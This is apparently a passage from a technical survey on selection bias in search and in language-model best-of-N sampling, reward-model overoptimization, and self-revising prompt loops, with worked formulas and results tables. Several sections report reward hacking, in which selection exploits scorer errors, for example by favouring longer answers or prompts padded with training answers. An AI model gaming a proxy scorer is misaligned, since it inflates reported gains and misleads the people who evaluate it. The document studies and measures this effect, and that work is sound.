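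Dam (2025), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search*, extends these results to actions that can take any value in a range, such as how hard a robot should push. The algorithm repeatedly splits the range in half and runs more simulations in the promising parts. The average over a part understates the best action in it, so the exploration bonus includes an extra term that shrinks as the parts get smaller. The error after n simulations falls as n^(−ζ), for a ζ below one half. The method outperformed several earlier ones on robotic tasks.

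*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) replaces the average over chance outcomes with a measure that gives bad outcomes extra weight, and proves that the search still converges with power bonuses. Such a measure can bias estimates even without a choice between actions. For payoffs, it is usually minus the logarithm of the average of e^(−X). If the payoff X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the measure equals 0.38. Two sampled payoffs are both 0 a quarter of the time, both 1 a quarter of the time and mixed half the time, which gives estimates of 0, 1 and 0.38. These estimates average 0.44, so a planner with few samples would underrate the risk even before it took a maximum.

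## Picking the best of many answers from a language model

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. In *best-of-N* sampling, a program draws N answers, a scorer rates each one, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The program takes a maximum only once, so errors can't build up from level to level as they do in tree search. But it may choose among thousands of answers, and, as with AlphaZero's network, scoring the same answer again often doesn't reduce the error.

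The scorer is often itself a language model, with an extra output that gives an answer a numerical score. Developers train a *reward model* on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. A *verifier* estimates the probability that an answer is right. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained an early verifier on GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 school math problems (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). They trained a model to solve the problems, drew 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained the verifier to predict the labels. When the verifier picked among 100 solutions from a model with 6 billion parameters, the result was slightly better than that of a model with 175 billion parameters that answered once.

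### Why independent errors never make sampling harmful

Suppose the quality of a model's answers to a question is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer adds an independent normal error with the same mean and standard deviation. The scores then have a variance of 2, so the shrinkage weight is one half, and answers with a score of s have an average quality of s/2.

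The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 × √2 = 2.50. The quality of that answer averages half as much, 1.25, so its score overstates its quality by an average of 1.25, which is the optimizer's curse. The table gives the same results for other numbers of answers.

| Answers drawn | Score of the chosen answer | Its true quality | Quality with a perfect scorer |
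|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Going from 16 answers to 100 adds 0.52 to the true quality, and adding another 0.52 takes 900 more answers. The gains shrink but never become losses, because drawing one more answer cannot lower the highest score, and a higher score means a higher average quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) proved this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for normal errors and, approximately, for small errors of any shape. The argument applies to any scorer for which average quality rises with the score, so more sampling can do harm only if average quality falls over some range of high scores.

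### Errors with heavy tails

Tweedie's formula, which corrected the scores of the 6,033 genes, shows when this happens. It estimates whatever lies beneath a normal error, but it works equally well with the roles reversed, so that quality is the normal part of the score. If f is the density of the scores, the average error at a score of s is then s plus the slope of log f. Quality is the rest of the score:

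average quality at score s = −(slope of log f at s)

The average quality of answers with a high score s depends on how fast the density of scores falls in the upper tail. If the errors are normal, the slope of the log density is −s/2 and the average quality is s/2, as before. If the density of errors falls exponentially on both sides and their standard deviation is 1, the slope approaches −1.41, so the average quality of the chosen answer levels off at 1.41 as the program draws more answers.

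If the density falls only as a power of the error, the errors have a *heavy tail*. Suppose it falls as 1/s⁴. The slope of the log density is then about −4/s, so the average quality is about 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.1 at a score of 40. With enough answers, the highest score nearly always belongs to an ordinary answer with a very large error. As the number of answers grows, the gain from sampling therefore rises at first and then falls back toward zero.

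### Wrong answers with more variable scores

Heavy tails alone only cancel the gain, but the chosen answer can be worse than a single random one if the errors depend on whether an answer is right. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions with definite right answers. If a share p of the model's answers are right, then N draws contain about Np right answers and N(1 − p) wrong ones. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one.

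For very large N, accuracy depends on the upper tails of the score distributions for right and wrong answers. It approaches 100% if the right answers' tail dominates and zero if the wrong answers' tail does. In the critical case where the tails stay balanced, accuracy settles somewhere in between.

For normal distributions, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The mean matters most when n is small, but the term with σ keeps growing. The distribution with the larger standard deviation therefore wins in the end, and the critical case arises only if the two distributions are identical. If wrong answers have a lower mean but a larger standard deviation, accuracy first rises and then falls. Setting the two maxima equal gives the number of answers at which the wrong ones catch up:

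n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Scores for the right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and scores for the wrong ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Answers drawn | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that best-of-N picks a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
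| 2 | 75% | 66% |
| 4 | 94% | 73% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 72% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

The formula gives an n* of 7.4, close to the actual peak. But n* is very sensitive to the difference in spread. If the right answers had a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 0.5, n* would be about 5 × 10²¹, and nobody would ever draw enough answers to see the decline.

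Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a model and a mathematics or programming problem. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As the number of answers to pick from grew, accuracy rose steadily in some settings, leveled off in others and fell in others.

### Answers unlike those the scorer learned from

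Errors also grow when the search turns up answers unlike those the scorer was trained on. Cobbe and colleagues found in 2021 that accuracy on GSM8K rose with the number of solutions sampled per problem, up to about 400, and then began to fall. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that the scorer rated highly.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect more precisely. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then picked the answer that a smaller model scored highest out of n and checked that answer's gold-standard score.

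They plotted the results against the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the model's usual answers. For best-of-n it depends only on n. Rank every possible answer by score on a scale from 0 to 1. A random answer is equally likely to be anywhere on this scale, while the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹ at position u. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over the chosen answers, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold-standard gain closely followed

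gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the scorer. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models, and models trained on more comparisons, had higher peaks.

The gain declines gradually past its peak. If it peaks at 1,000 answers, where d is 2.43, the formula implies that 91% of the peak gain remains at 60,000 answers and that the gain reaches zero only at about 50 billion.

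Because independent noise alone can't make the curve turn down, Gao and colleagues attributed the βd term mainly to answers outside the scorer's training data. For example, if good answers in the training data are usually longer, the scorer may learn to reward length. Best-of-n then favors ever longer answers, even after extra length stops helping. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen models produce very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

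They found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model the true qualities of answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. At divergence K, no way of choosing can gain more than σ√(2K) on average. For 16 answers this limit is 1.92σ, and a perfect scorer gains 1.77σ. The data also limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so the gain can't be much more than that from picking the best of 2M draws, which is about σ√(2 log 2M).

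To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained smaller ones on M comparisons it had labelled, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then drew up to 8,192 answers per question and recorded the highest gold-standard gain. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this highest gain, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The first two are too close to settle the exact formula, but both imply diminishing returns from more data. For example, √(log M) rises by only 40% when M rises 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000.

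### Flipping a verifier's verdicts

It is hard to know how much of a shortfall comes from a real scorer's errors. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) controlled the errors directly. A language model with 1 billion parameters answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each. A program checked every response against the correct answer. Hou then reversed a random share of the verdicts and used the altered verdicts to pick one response per question.

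| How the response was picked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect verdicts | 0.772 |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 0.531 |
| 30% flipped | 0.287 |
| 50% flipped | 0.211 |
| Check of the format only | 0.213 |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 0.455 |
| No selection | 0.209 |

Picking the most common answer worked better than using a verifier that was wrong 30% of the time. The format check was perfectly reliable, but it tested only whether a response had the required layout, which is weak evidence that the answer is right.

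It may seem surprising that a verifier that is right 90% of the time loses so much. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula that helps to explain it. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, the verifier accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, and the program picks at random among the accepted answers. An accepted answer is right with probability

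tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Under this rule, the chance of success is the chance that an accepted answer is correct times the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. As the number of samples N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the chance of success rises toward the first factor but never exceeds it.

With 10% of verdicts flipped, t is 0.9 and f is 0.1. If the model had a 20.9% chance of answering each question correctly, the ceiling would be 70%. But some questions are much harder than others. On a question the model gets right half the time, the ceiling is 90%. On one it gets right once in 32 tries, the ceiling is 23%, because the verifier wrongly accepts about three answers for every right one it checks. On about 23% of the questions, none of the 32 responses was right.

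Hou also used the flipped verdicts as the reward for training the model. With 10% flipped, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the gain from perfect verdicts, while selection achieved 57%. Training averages over many verdicts, so random mistakes partly cancel, but selection depends on the verdicts for the answers to one question. The format check was a bad reward as well. It achieved 16% and 30% of the gain, because averaging doesn't remove a systematic fault. The experiment used a small model, easy mathematics and random errors, so its figures don't carry over to learned scorers, whose mistakes tend to favor the same wrong answers.

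### Verifiers in 2026

Current scorers differ greatly in how well they hold up as more answers are sampled. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) applied 17 of them to the same sets of candidate answers. Their own verifier checks a solution forward and backward and can run code to test calculations. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each of several scorers picked a right answer. MATH500 is a set of 500 harder problems.

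| Scorer | GSM8K, N = 32 | GSM8K, N = 128 | MATH500, N = 32 | MATH500, N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic-Verifier-Qwen3-4B | 93.0 | 93.3 | 73.8 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 94.5 | 95.4 | 65.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 87.5 | 87.6 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 77.9 | 73.4 | 45.6 | 46.6 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 66.0 | 57.5 | 36.0 | 31.0 |

EurusPRM-Stage2 got worse on both sets as N grew. In another test in the same paper, first attempts at GSM8K problems were right about 81% of the time, so using this scorer to choose an answer was probably worse than taking the first one.

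A strong verifier may get good results by solving the problem itself and then looking for its own answer among the candidates, so good results don't show that it is good at choosing. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates solving from choosing in tests on videos. Weak verifiers often chose by an answer's position in the list instead of by the video. Selection also produced real gains, including 7.94 points over a majority vote on one benchmark.

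Small models are bad at picking the best of their own answers. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), when models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters chose among their own answers, their choices were right 8 to 17 percentage points less often than a majority vote over the same answers. A programming mistake at first hid this gap by scoring the majority vote instead of the model's choice.

Verifiers also need retesting whenever the model that writes the answers changes. On the HumanEval programming problems, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by an early model, Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those by the stronger GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, which a fixed set of tests is less likely to catch.

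### Drawing fewer answers

If accuracy peaks at N answers, the simplest remedy is to stop there. Finding the peak requires questions with known answers, a fixed model and a fixed scorer. Iyengar's method starts with a pilot that draws a few dozen answers to each such question. It then estimates how question difficulty and verifier errors vary, and predicts the accuracy of each possible plan, meaning which models to use, how many answers to draw and how much to verify. On new questions, the method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in every setting, while each fixed rule, such as "use the strongest model", fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. The method assumes that future questions resemble those in the pilot.

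Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no known answers. As scores for a question come in, the program fits two overlapping normal curves to them, treating the one with the higher mean as the scores of right answers and the other as the scores of wrong ones. If the wrong answers' curve is wider, the program calculates n* and stops once it has drawn that many answers, with a minimum of 32. With a scorer especially prone to the decline, the rule improved accuracy and reduced computation in the settings where accuracy fell with N, but it did not help where accuracy kept rising.

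The rule assumes that right answers score higher on average and that the scores form two roughly normal groups. If the scorer systematically favors one kind of wrong answer, the program will mistake those answers for the right ones. The minimum of 32 answers can also be too high, as in the example where accuracy peaks at about 6.

Other adaptive methods aim to save computation. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, draw one batch of answers and then decide whether a second is worth the cost and the wait. They convert each score to its percentile among all the answers the model might give. If the best answer so far is at percentile u, written as a fraction, then n more answers raise the best percentile by an average of

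(1 − u) − (1 − uⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1)

Eight more answers raise the best score by an average of 39 percentile points if it is at the 50th percentile, but by only 0.9 if it is at the 95th. These percentiles rank answers by score, not by true quality. A very high score ends the search even if the answer is wrong, so the method depends on a reliable scorer.

### Adjusting the scores

Shrinking every score by the same factor corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking, as with the charities. Changing which answer wins requires adjusting some scores differently from others.

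In the example where wrong answers have more variable scores, an answer is most likely to be right, with a chance of 80%, when its score is 1.33. At a score of 3 the chance is only 6%. With a large N, picking the answer whose score is closest to 1.33 would be right about 80% of the time, while picking the highest score would almost never be right. But estimating the chance at each score requires answers whose correctness is known, and such data are scarcest at the extreme scores that matter most. The same scarcity made Tweedie's formula unreliable for the top gene.

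Averaging several scorers helps if their errors are independent. In the normal example, averaging four such scorers cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the true quality of the best of 16 from 1.25 to 1.58. Averaging doesn't remove errors the scorers share. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH500 problems and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of the models. Taking a majority of nine verdicts rather than one made almost no difference there. Majority voting raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on a set of science questions where the models agreed less about wrong answers.

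Another approach is to penalize answers that the original model would rarely give, because the scorer probably saw few like them. When Gao and colleagues added such a penalty while training a model against a reward model, it had the same effect as stopping the training earlier. The best true quality the model reached at a given divergence from the original stayed the same, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Yano and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, which argues that such a penalty can't prevent the problem if the scorer's errors have heavy tails, because an enormous error can outweigh any moderate penalty.

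*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes "hedging", or using the score less aggressively than best-of-N does. One such method, Best-of-Poisson, generates a random number of answers. The tool HedgeTune looks for the setting at which true quality peaks. In the paper's experiments, hedging clearly beat ordinary best-of-N and needed little extra computation. But HedgeTune needs reliable quality ratings for a sample of answers, and the setting it finds may be wrong for other kinds of questions.

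### Checking parts of an answer

Sometimes nobody can reliably score a whole answer, but people or programs can check single claims in it. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, tested this kind of checking on questions about medical images. Their program lists the claims in the candidate answers, such as which organ a scan shows, and notes which candidates agree or disagree with each one. It then uses a limited budget for the checks most likely to change which answer it picks. A claim that all the leading candidates share isn't worth checking, because the result would raise or lower them all together.

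Suppose 64 candidate answers cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims. Checking the six claims identifies the right answer, while checking whole answers one at a time takes 61 checks to be more than 95% sure of finding it. Real answers seldom divide so cleanly into separate claims, and most share mistakes with one another.

The possible gain also depends on how much the checks reveal beyond what the program already knew. If answers have a quality between 0 and 1, and the checks provide I nats of information about it (nats are units based on natural logarithms), the expected quality of the chosen answer can rise by at most √(I/2). With 0.02 nats, the limit is 0.1.

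The method improved the choice when the checks were accurate and the candidates disagreed about the claims. In the four sets of medical questions, though, all 16 candidates were wrong on 18% to 39% of the questions, so checking could not have found a right answer to those.

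## Language models that revise their own instructions

In best-of-N sampling, a lucky score affects only one answer. Many developers now let a language model improve its own instructions in a loop, where the winner of each round becomes the starting point for the next. The model reads its current instruction and some of its mistakes, writes several new versions, and tries each on a small *selection set* of test items. The best new version replaces the current instruction, called the *incumbent*, if it scores higher. The next round usually reuses the same items. Developers improve an agent's tools and code in the same way.

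In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) calculated and then measured how much this "keep if better" rule exaggerates progress.

### The error in a measured gain

A rewrite's true effect is the change it makes to the model's accuracy over all the items it might meet. The loop sees only the change on the selection set, which Hu and Tang treat as a sum of three parts:

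measured gain = true effect + shared error + own error

All the rewrites in a round are compared with the same incumbent on the same items, so they share an error. If the incumbent happened to do badly on those items, every rewrite looks better than it is. Each rewrite also has its own error, which comes from its luck on the items. The true effects, the shared error and the rewrites' own errors are independent and normally distributed. The true effects have mean m and variance τ², and the rewrites' own errors have variance σ².

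The shared error moves all the rewrites together, so it has no influence on which one wins. On average, the measured gain of the best of K rewrites is too high by

κ × σ²/√(τ² + σ²) + average shared error

The first term is the formula for investment projects with correlated errors, where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.03 when K = 4). The second term is zero if the loop draws fresh items every round.

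In trial runs with a small model on one task, rewrites after the first round had an average effect of −9.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If each item contributes an error variance of 0.1, which is within the range that Hu and Tang measured, and half of it is shared, the best-scoring of four rewrites looks 3.6 points better than it is with 16 items and 0.3 points better with 256.

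These figures cover every round's best rewrite, including those the loop rejects. The overestimate is larger for accepted rewrites, because the loop accepts a harmful rewrite only when measurement error makes it look helpful. If a single rewrite lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the measurement error, its measured gain is right on average. But it looks like an improvement only when the error in its favor exceeds one standard deviation, and in those cases the error averages 1.53 standard deviations.

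When most proposals are harmful, a loop should therefore demand more than a positive gain. With no shared error, σ² is the whole error variance, and the executive's correction gives a posterior mean of wV + (1 − w)m for a measured gain of V. This is positive only if

V > −m × σ²/τ²

In the example, the threshold is 11.7 points with 16 items and 0.7 points with 256. Each is just under two items, because the error variance and the value of one item shrink in the same proportion. The usual rule, which Hu and Tang call greedy, accepts a net gain of one item. The threshold is best only for a single decision, and it requires knowing m and τ.

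### What the loops gained

Hu and Tang ran the loop with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school math problems (GSM8K). Each run began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In every round the model received four of its mistakes and wrote four rewrites of the instruction. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on another 600 items that played no part in the choices.

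In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on these held-out items. First-round rewrites often helped, and on TREC 75% to 100% of them were improvements. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the current instructions, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a stronger model to propose the rewrites barely changed this.

For the main study, they wrote down the design and hypotheses in advance and ran each setting eight times. The mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table shows the greedy rule's results in percentage points. The excess is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

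| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Excess, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

On Banking77 with 16 items, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell slightly. A larger selection set always brought the score closer to true accuracy, but it clearly improved the final instruction only on TREC, where there was more room for improvement.

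*Scale and Selection* (2026) found a similar pattern with robot-controlling agents that revised the code and instructions around them for 30 rounds. With 10 selection cases, success on those cases rose from 30% to 70%, but success on held-out cases was 54%, compared with 51% for the starting version. With 100 selection cases, success on those cases rose less, from 41% to 60%, but held-out success reached 67%.

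### When the incumbent was lucky

The formula describes the first round, before anyone has used the selection set to choose anything. Hu and Tang compared its predictions with the 72 rewrites that greedy loops accepted in that round. On average, the measured gains were too high by 9.1 points with 16 items, where the formula predicted 9.0, and by 3.2 points with 64 items, where it predicted 3.8. In individual settings, the formula's predictions were several points too high or too low.

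From the second round on, the incumbent may have won partly by luck on the same items used to test its rivals. Every rewrite's measured gain includes its own luck minus the incumbent's, so the error these gains share no longer averages zero. Suppose an incumbent with a true accuracy of 60% got 12 of the 16 items right. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 70% must get at least 13 right to replace it, which happens only about a quarter of the time if its luck is independent of the incumbent's. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. The effect is weaker if the rewrite gives mostly the same answers as the incumbent, because the two then share most of their luck.

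Lock-in would work like a hidden acceptance threshold, which isn't necessarily bad when most rewrites do harm. The evidence is consistent with lock-in. With 16 items, gains over an incumbent that had already won on the same items were overstated by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points the model gives for fresh items. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite, the share that looked better than the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20, while the share that scored better on held-out items fell only from 50% to 16%. But most of those late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement, so they may not be real.

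Drawing new items each round removes any luck the incumbent had on earlier items from the comparison. Hu and Tang tried this in three runs on TREC with 64 items. The loops accepted 33 changes instead of 16, but their held-out gain was smaller, at 14.4 points rather than 21.3. This was one small test, and the runs with new items also had fewer usable rewrites per round.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

Developers often use ready-made prompt optimizers instead of writing their own loop. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, GEPA, which keeps a pool of prompts. GEPA picks a prompt that does best on some of the validation items, runs it on a few training tasks, and has a second model read the transcripts and write a revision. If the revision does better on those tasks, GEPA scores it on the whole validation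 set and adds it to the pool. At the end it returns the prompt with the highest validation score. Another optimizer, MIPROv2, writes its list of candidate instructions at the start and searches among them.

Hu and Tang ran both with newer Qwen models. In their runs, the reported gain is the rise in validation score, and GEPA has a budget of 2,250 scored answers.

| Optimizer and task | Validation items | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
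|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA's real gains did not grow with the size of the validation set. A large set uses up the budget quickly, so GEPA built a pool of only 9 prompts with 256 items, compared with 91 prompts with 16 items. MIPROv2 tried about the same instructions in both cases, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain but required 16 times as many scored answers.

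With 16 items, GEPA's exaggeration was larger than the formula predicts, up to 1.9 times as large. The formula treats the pool as a random collection, but GEPA builds it by repeatedly revising prompts that did well on the validation items.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, found a similar gap with a stronger model. They used GEPA on an agent, built on GPT-5.4, that writes reports with citations. Its score, out of 1, rose by 0.202 on 24 validation tasks but by only 0.079 on 500 held-out tasks. They attribute the gap to selection on a small, noisy set. Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions with their answers, but the prompt gained only 0.090 on those questions, and the validation tasks shared no topics with them. In two further runs the gap was 0.160 and 0.034, and this variation also points to chance.

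Equal gains during selection can hold up differently on new problems. Giummarra and colleagues applied GEPA and a similar tool, SkillOpt, to math problems with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and both showed a gain of 6 points during selection. On new problems, GEPA's gain held up (the share of correct answers rose from 85.2% to 90.8%), while SkillOpt's shrank to 0.4 points. To estimate what chance alone could produce, they took the item-by-item differences between the chosen prompt and the starting one, shifted them to average zero, and flipped their signs at random to simulate candidates. They then kept the best of as many simulated candidates as the tool had tried. The median gain from chance was 6.2 points for SkillOpt, which had tried 20 candidates on 50 items, and 1.9 points for GEPA, which had fully scored only 3 on 100 items. They treat the simulation as a rough check, since real candidates are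 related to one another.

### Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite

Hu and Tang tested three alternatives to the greedy rule. The first accepts a rewrite only if it beats the current instructions on a standard significance test. The second, select-then-confirm, picks the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. The third, the Bayes gate, applies the posterior-mean rule, allows for shared error, and takes its prior from a pilot run.

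The Bayes gate improved single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, and the gate did 0.77 points better. But over whole runs that reused one set of 16 items, the gate finished 2.1 points below the greedy rule and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 below, though both differences could be due to chance. The significance test lost 7.4 points on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one because it rejected nearly every rewrite, including early ones that would have helped a lot. If lock-in already blocks most bad rewrites, a stricter rule can prevent few more.

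Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, had judged strict rules more favorably. The PACE test works like a series of bets, starting with a wealth of 1 and using only the items that exactly one of the two prompts gets right. On each one, it bets half its wealth on the new prompt, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. The loop accepts the new prompt once the wealth reaches 20. If the new prompt is no better, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

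Shawn's loops used small Qwen models and 40 selection items. In runs where no real improvement was available, greedy loops accepted 13 to 21 changes each, and 72% to 100% of these brought no gain on a separate set of 120 items. The weakest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost no changes and stayed at the starting level. Many of the useless changes accepted by the greedy rule were harmless, though. With the largest model, the greedy loop accepted only useless changes, but the score did not fall.

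The two studies differ mainly in how much improvement was possible. When none is possible, rejecting every change is the best policy. In Shawn's other main test, the prompt contained a planted bad instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points, which any sensible test would detect. In a variant with a milder handicap, PACE gained 14 points and the greedy rule 18. On TREC, many moderate gains were available to Hu and Tang's loops, but there were few items to test them on, and a cautious rule misses the most improvement under those conditions. On a set of 16 items, PACE accepts a change only if it has at least eight more wins than losses. Greedy loops also did damage in Hu and Tang's early runs on Banking77, which lost 5.4 points, but not in the planned study.

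PACE's guarantee covers one candidate at a time, not a whole run, in which later proposals depend on what earlier tests revealed about the same items. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, extend the guarantee to the whole run with a method called REUSE. The proposing model never sees scores on the evaluation set, only which proposal, if any, was accepted. This limits the number of possible decision histories, and each history determines the next proposals without any further information from the items. REUSE divides a total error allowance of, say, 5% among all the comparisons that could arise in any of these histories.

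The allowance for each comparison quickly becomes tiny, so the method needs a lot of data. With four rewrites per round and half of the allowance used for the test, a first-round rewrite that loses no items must still win at least ten to be accepted. Sun and colleagues used sets of 2,000 and 10,000 items, on which an agent revised a program that classifies land by forest cover. In 30 runs with 2,000 items, the greedy rule accepted 13.0 changes per run, and 75 of the roughly 390 changes were false. REUSE accepted 3.2 per run, none of them false. The final programs improved by 7.04 points under the greedy rule and 7.02 under REUSE. Here too the stricter rule produced no better final result, but it avoided useless changes and its final score was hardly inflated.

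### Reporting what a loop has gained

Fresh items corrected the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the incumbent after 19 rounds on items that the loop had never used for selection. With 64 such items, this takes 128 extra scored answers, a tenth of the number used by a loop with 16 selection items. They compared the resulting estimate with two that need no new data, the loop's own reported gain and a version that shrinks each accepted gain according to the spread among its round's rewrites. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, in points.

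| Estimate of the gain | Bias, 16 selection items | Typical error, 16 items | Bias, 256 selection items | Typical error, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own figure | +10.8 | 15.5 | +1.8 | 4.7 |
| Shrunk figure | +0.7 | 10.7 | −1.4 | 5.3 |
| 64 fresh items | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| 128 fresh items | −0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |

Shrinkage removes most of the average bias, but its average error still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points depending on the model and task. It corrects a rewrite's lead over the others in its round, but not the luck that the incumbent has accumulated, which affects all of them alike. The estimate from 64 fresh items is unbiased, but its error of 5.7 points is about as large as the average true gain in those runs, 6.2 points. Detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. With 256 selection items, the loop's own estimate was slightly inflated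 but typically closer to the truth than the estimate from 64 fresh items.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate reporting method, SIREN, for use after the search ends. SIREN freezes a shortlist of candidate prompts and splits a separate pool of items in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to set a weight for every candidate and the other to measure the weighted average score. It then uses a bootstrap to compute confidence intervals that account for the selection. On math and law questions with eleven models, the highest score on the shortlist was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value on average, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points.

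Part of that advantage arises because Xu and colleagues computed the reference with SIREN's own weighting. The weights favor the top prompts only slightly, since a prompt that scores 35% gets about 11% more weight than one that scores 25%. SIREN's figure is therefore close to the shortlist's average. A developer who will use only the top prompt may get a better score than that average, but would need to test the prompt on fresh items to find out how much better.
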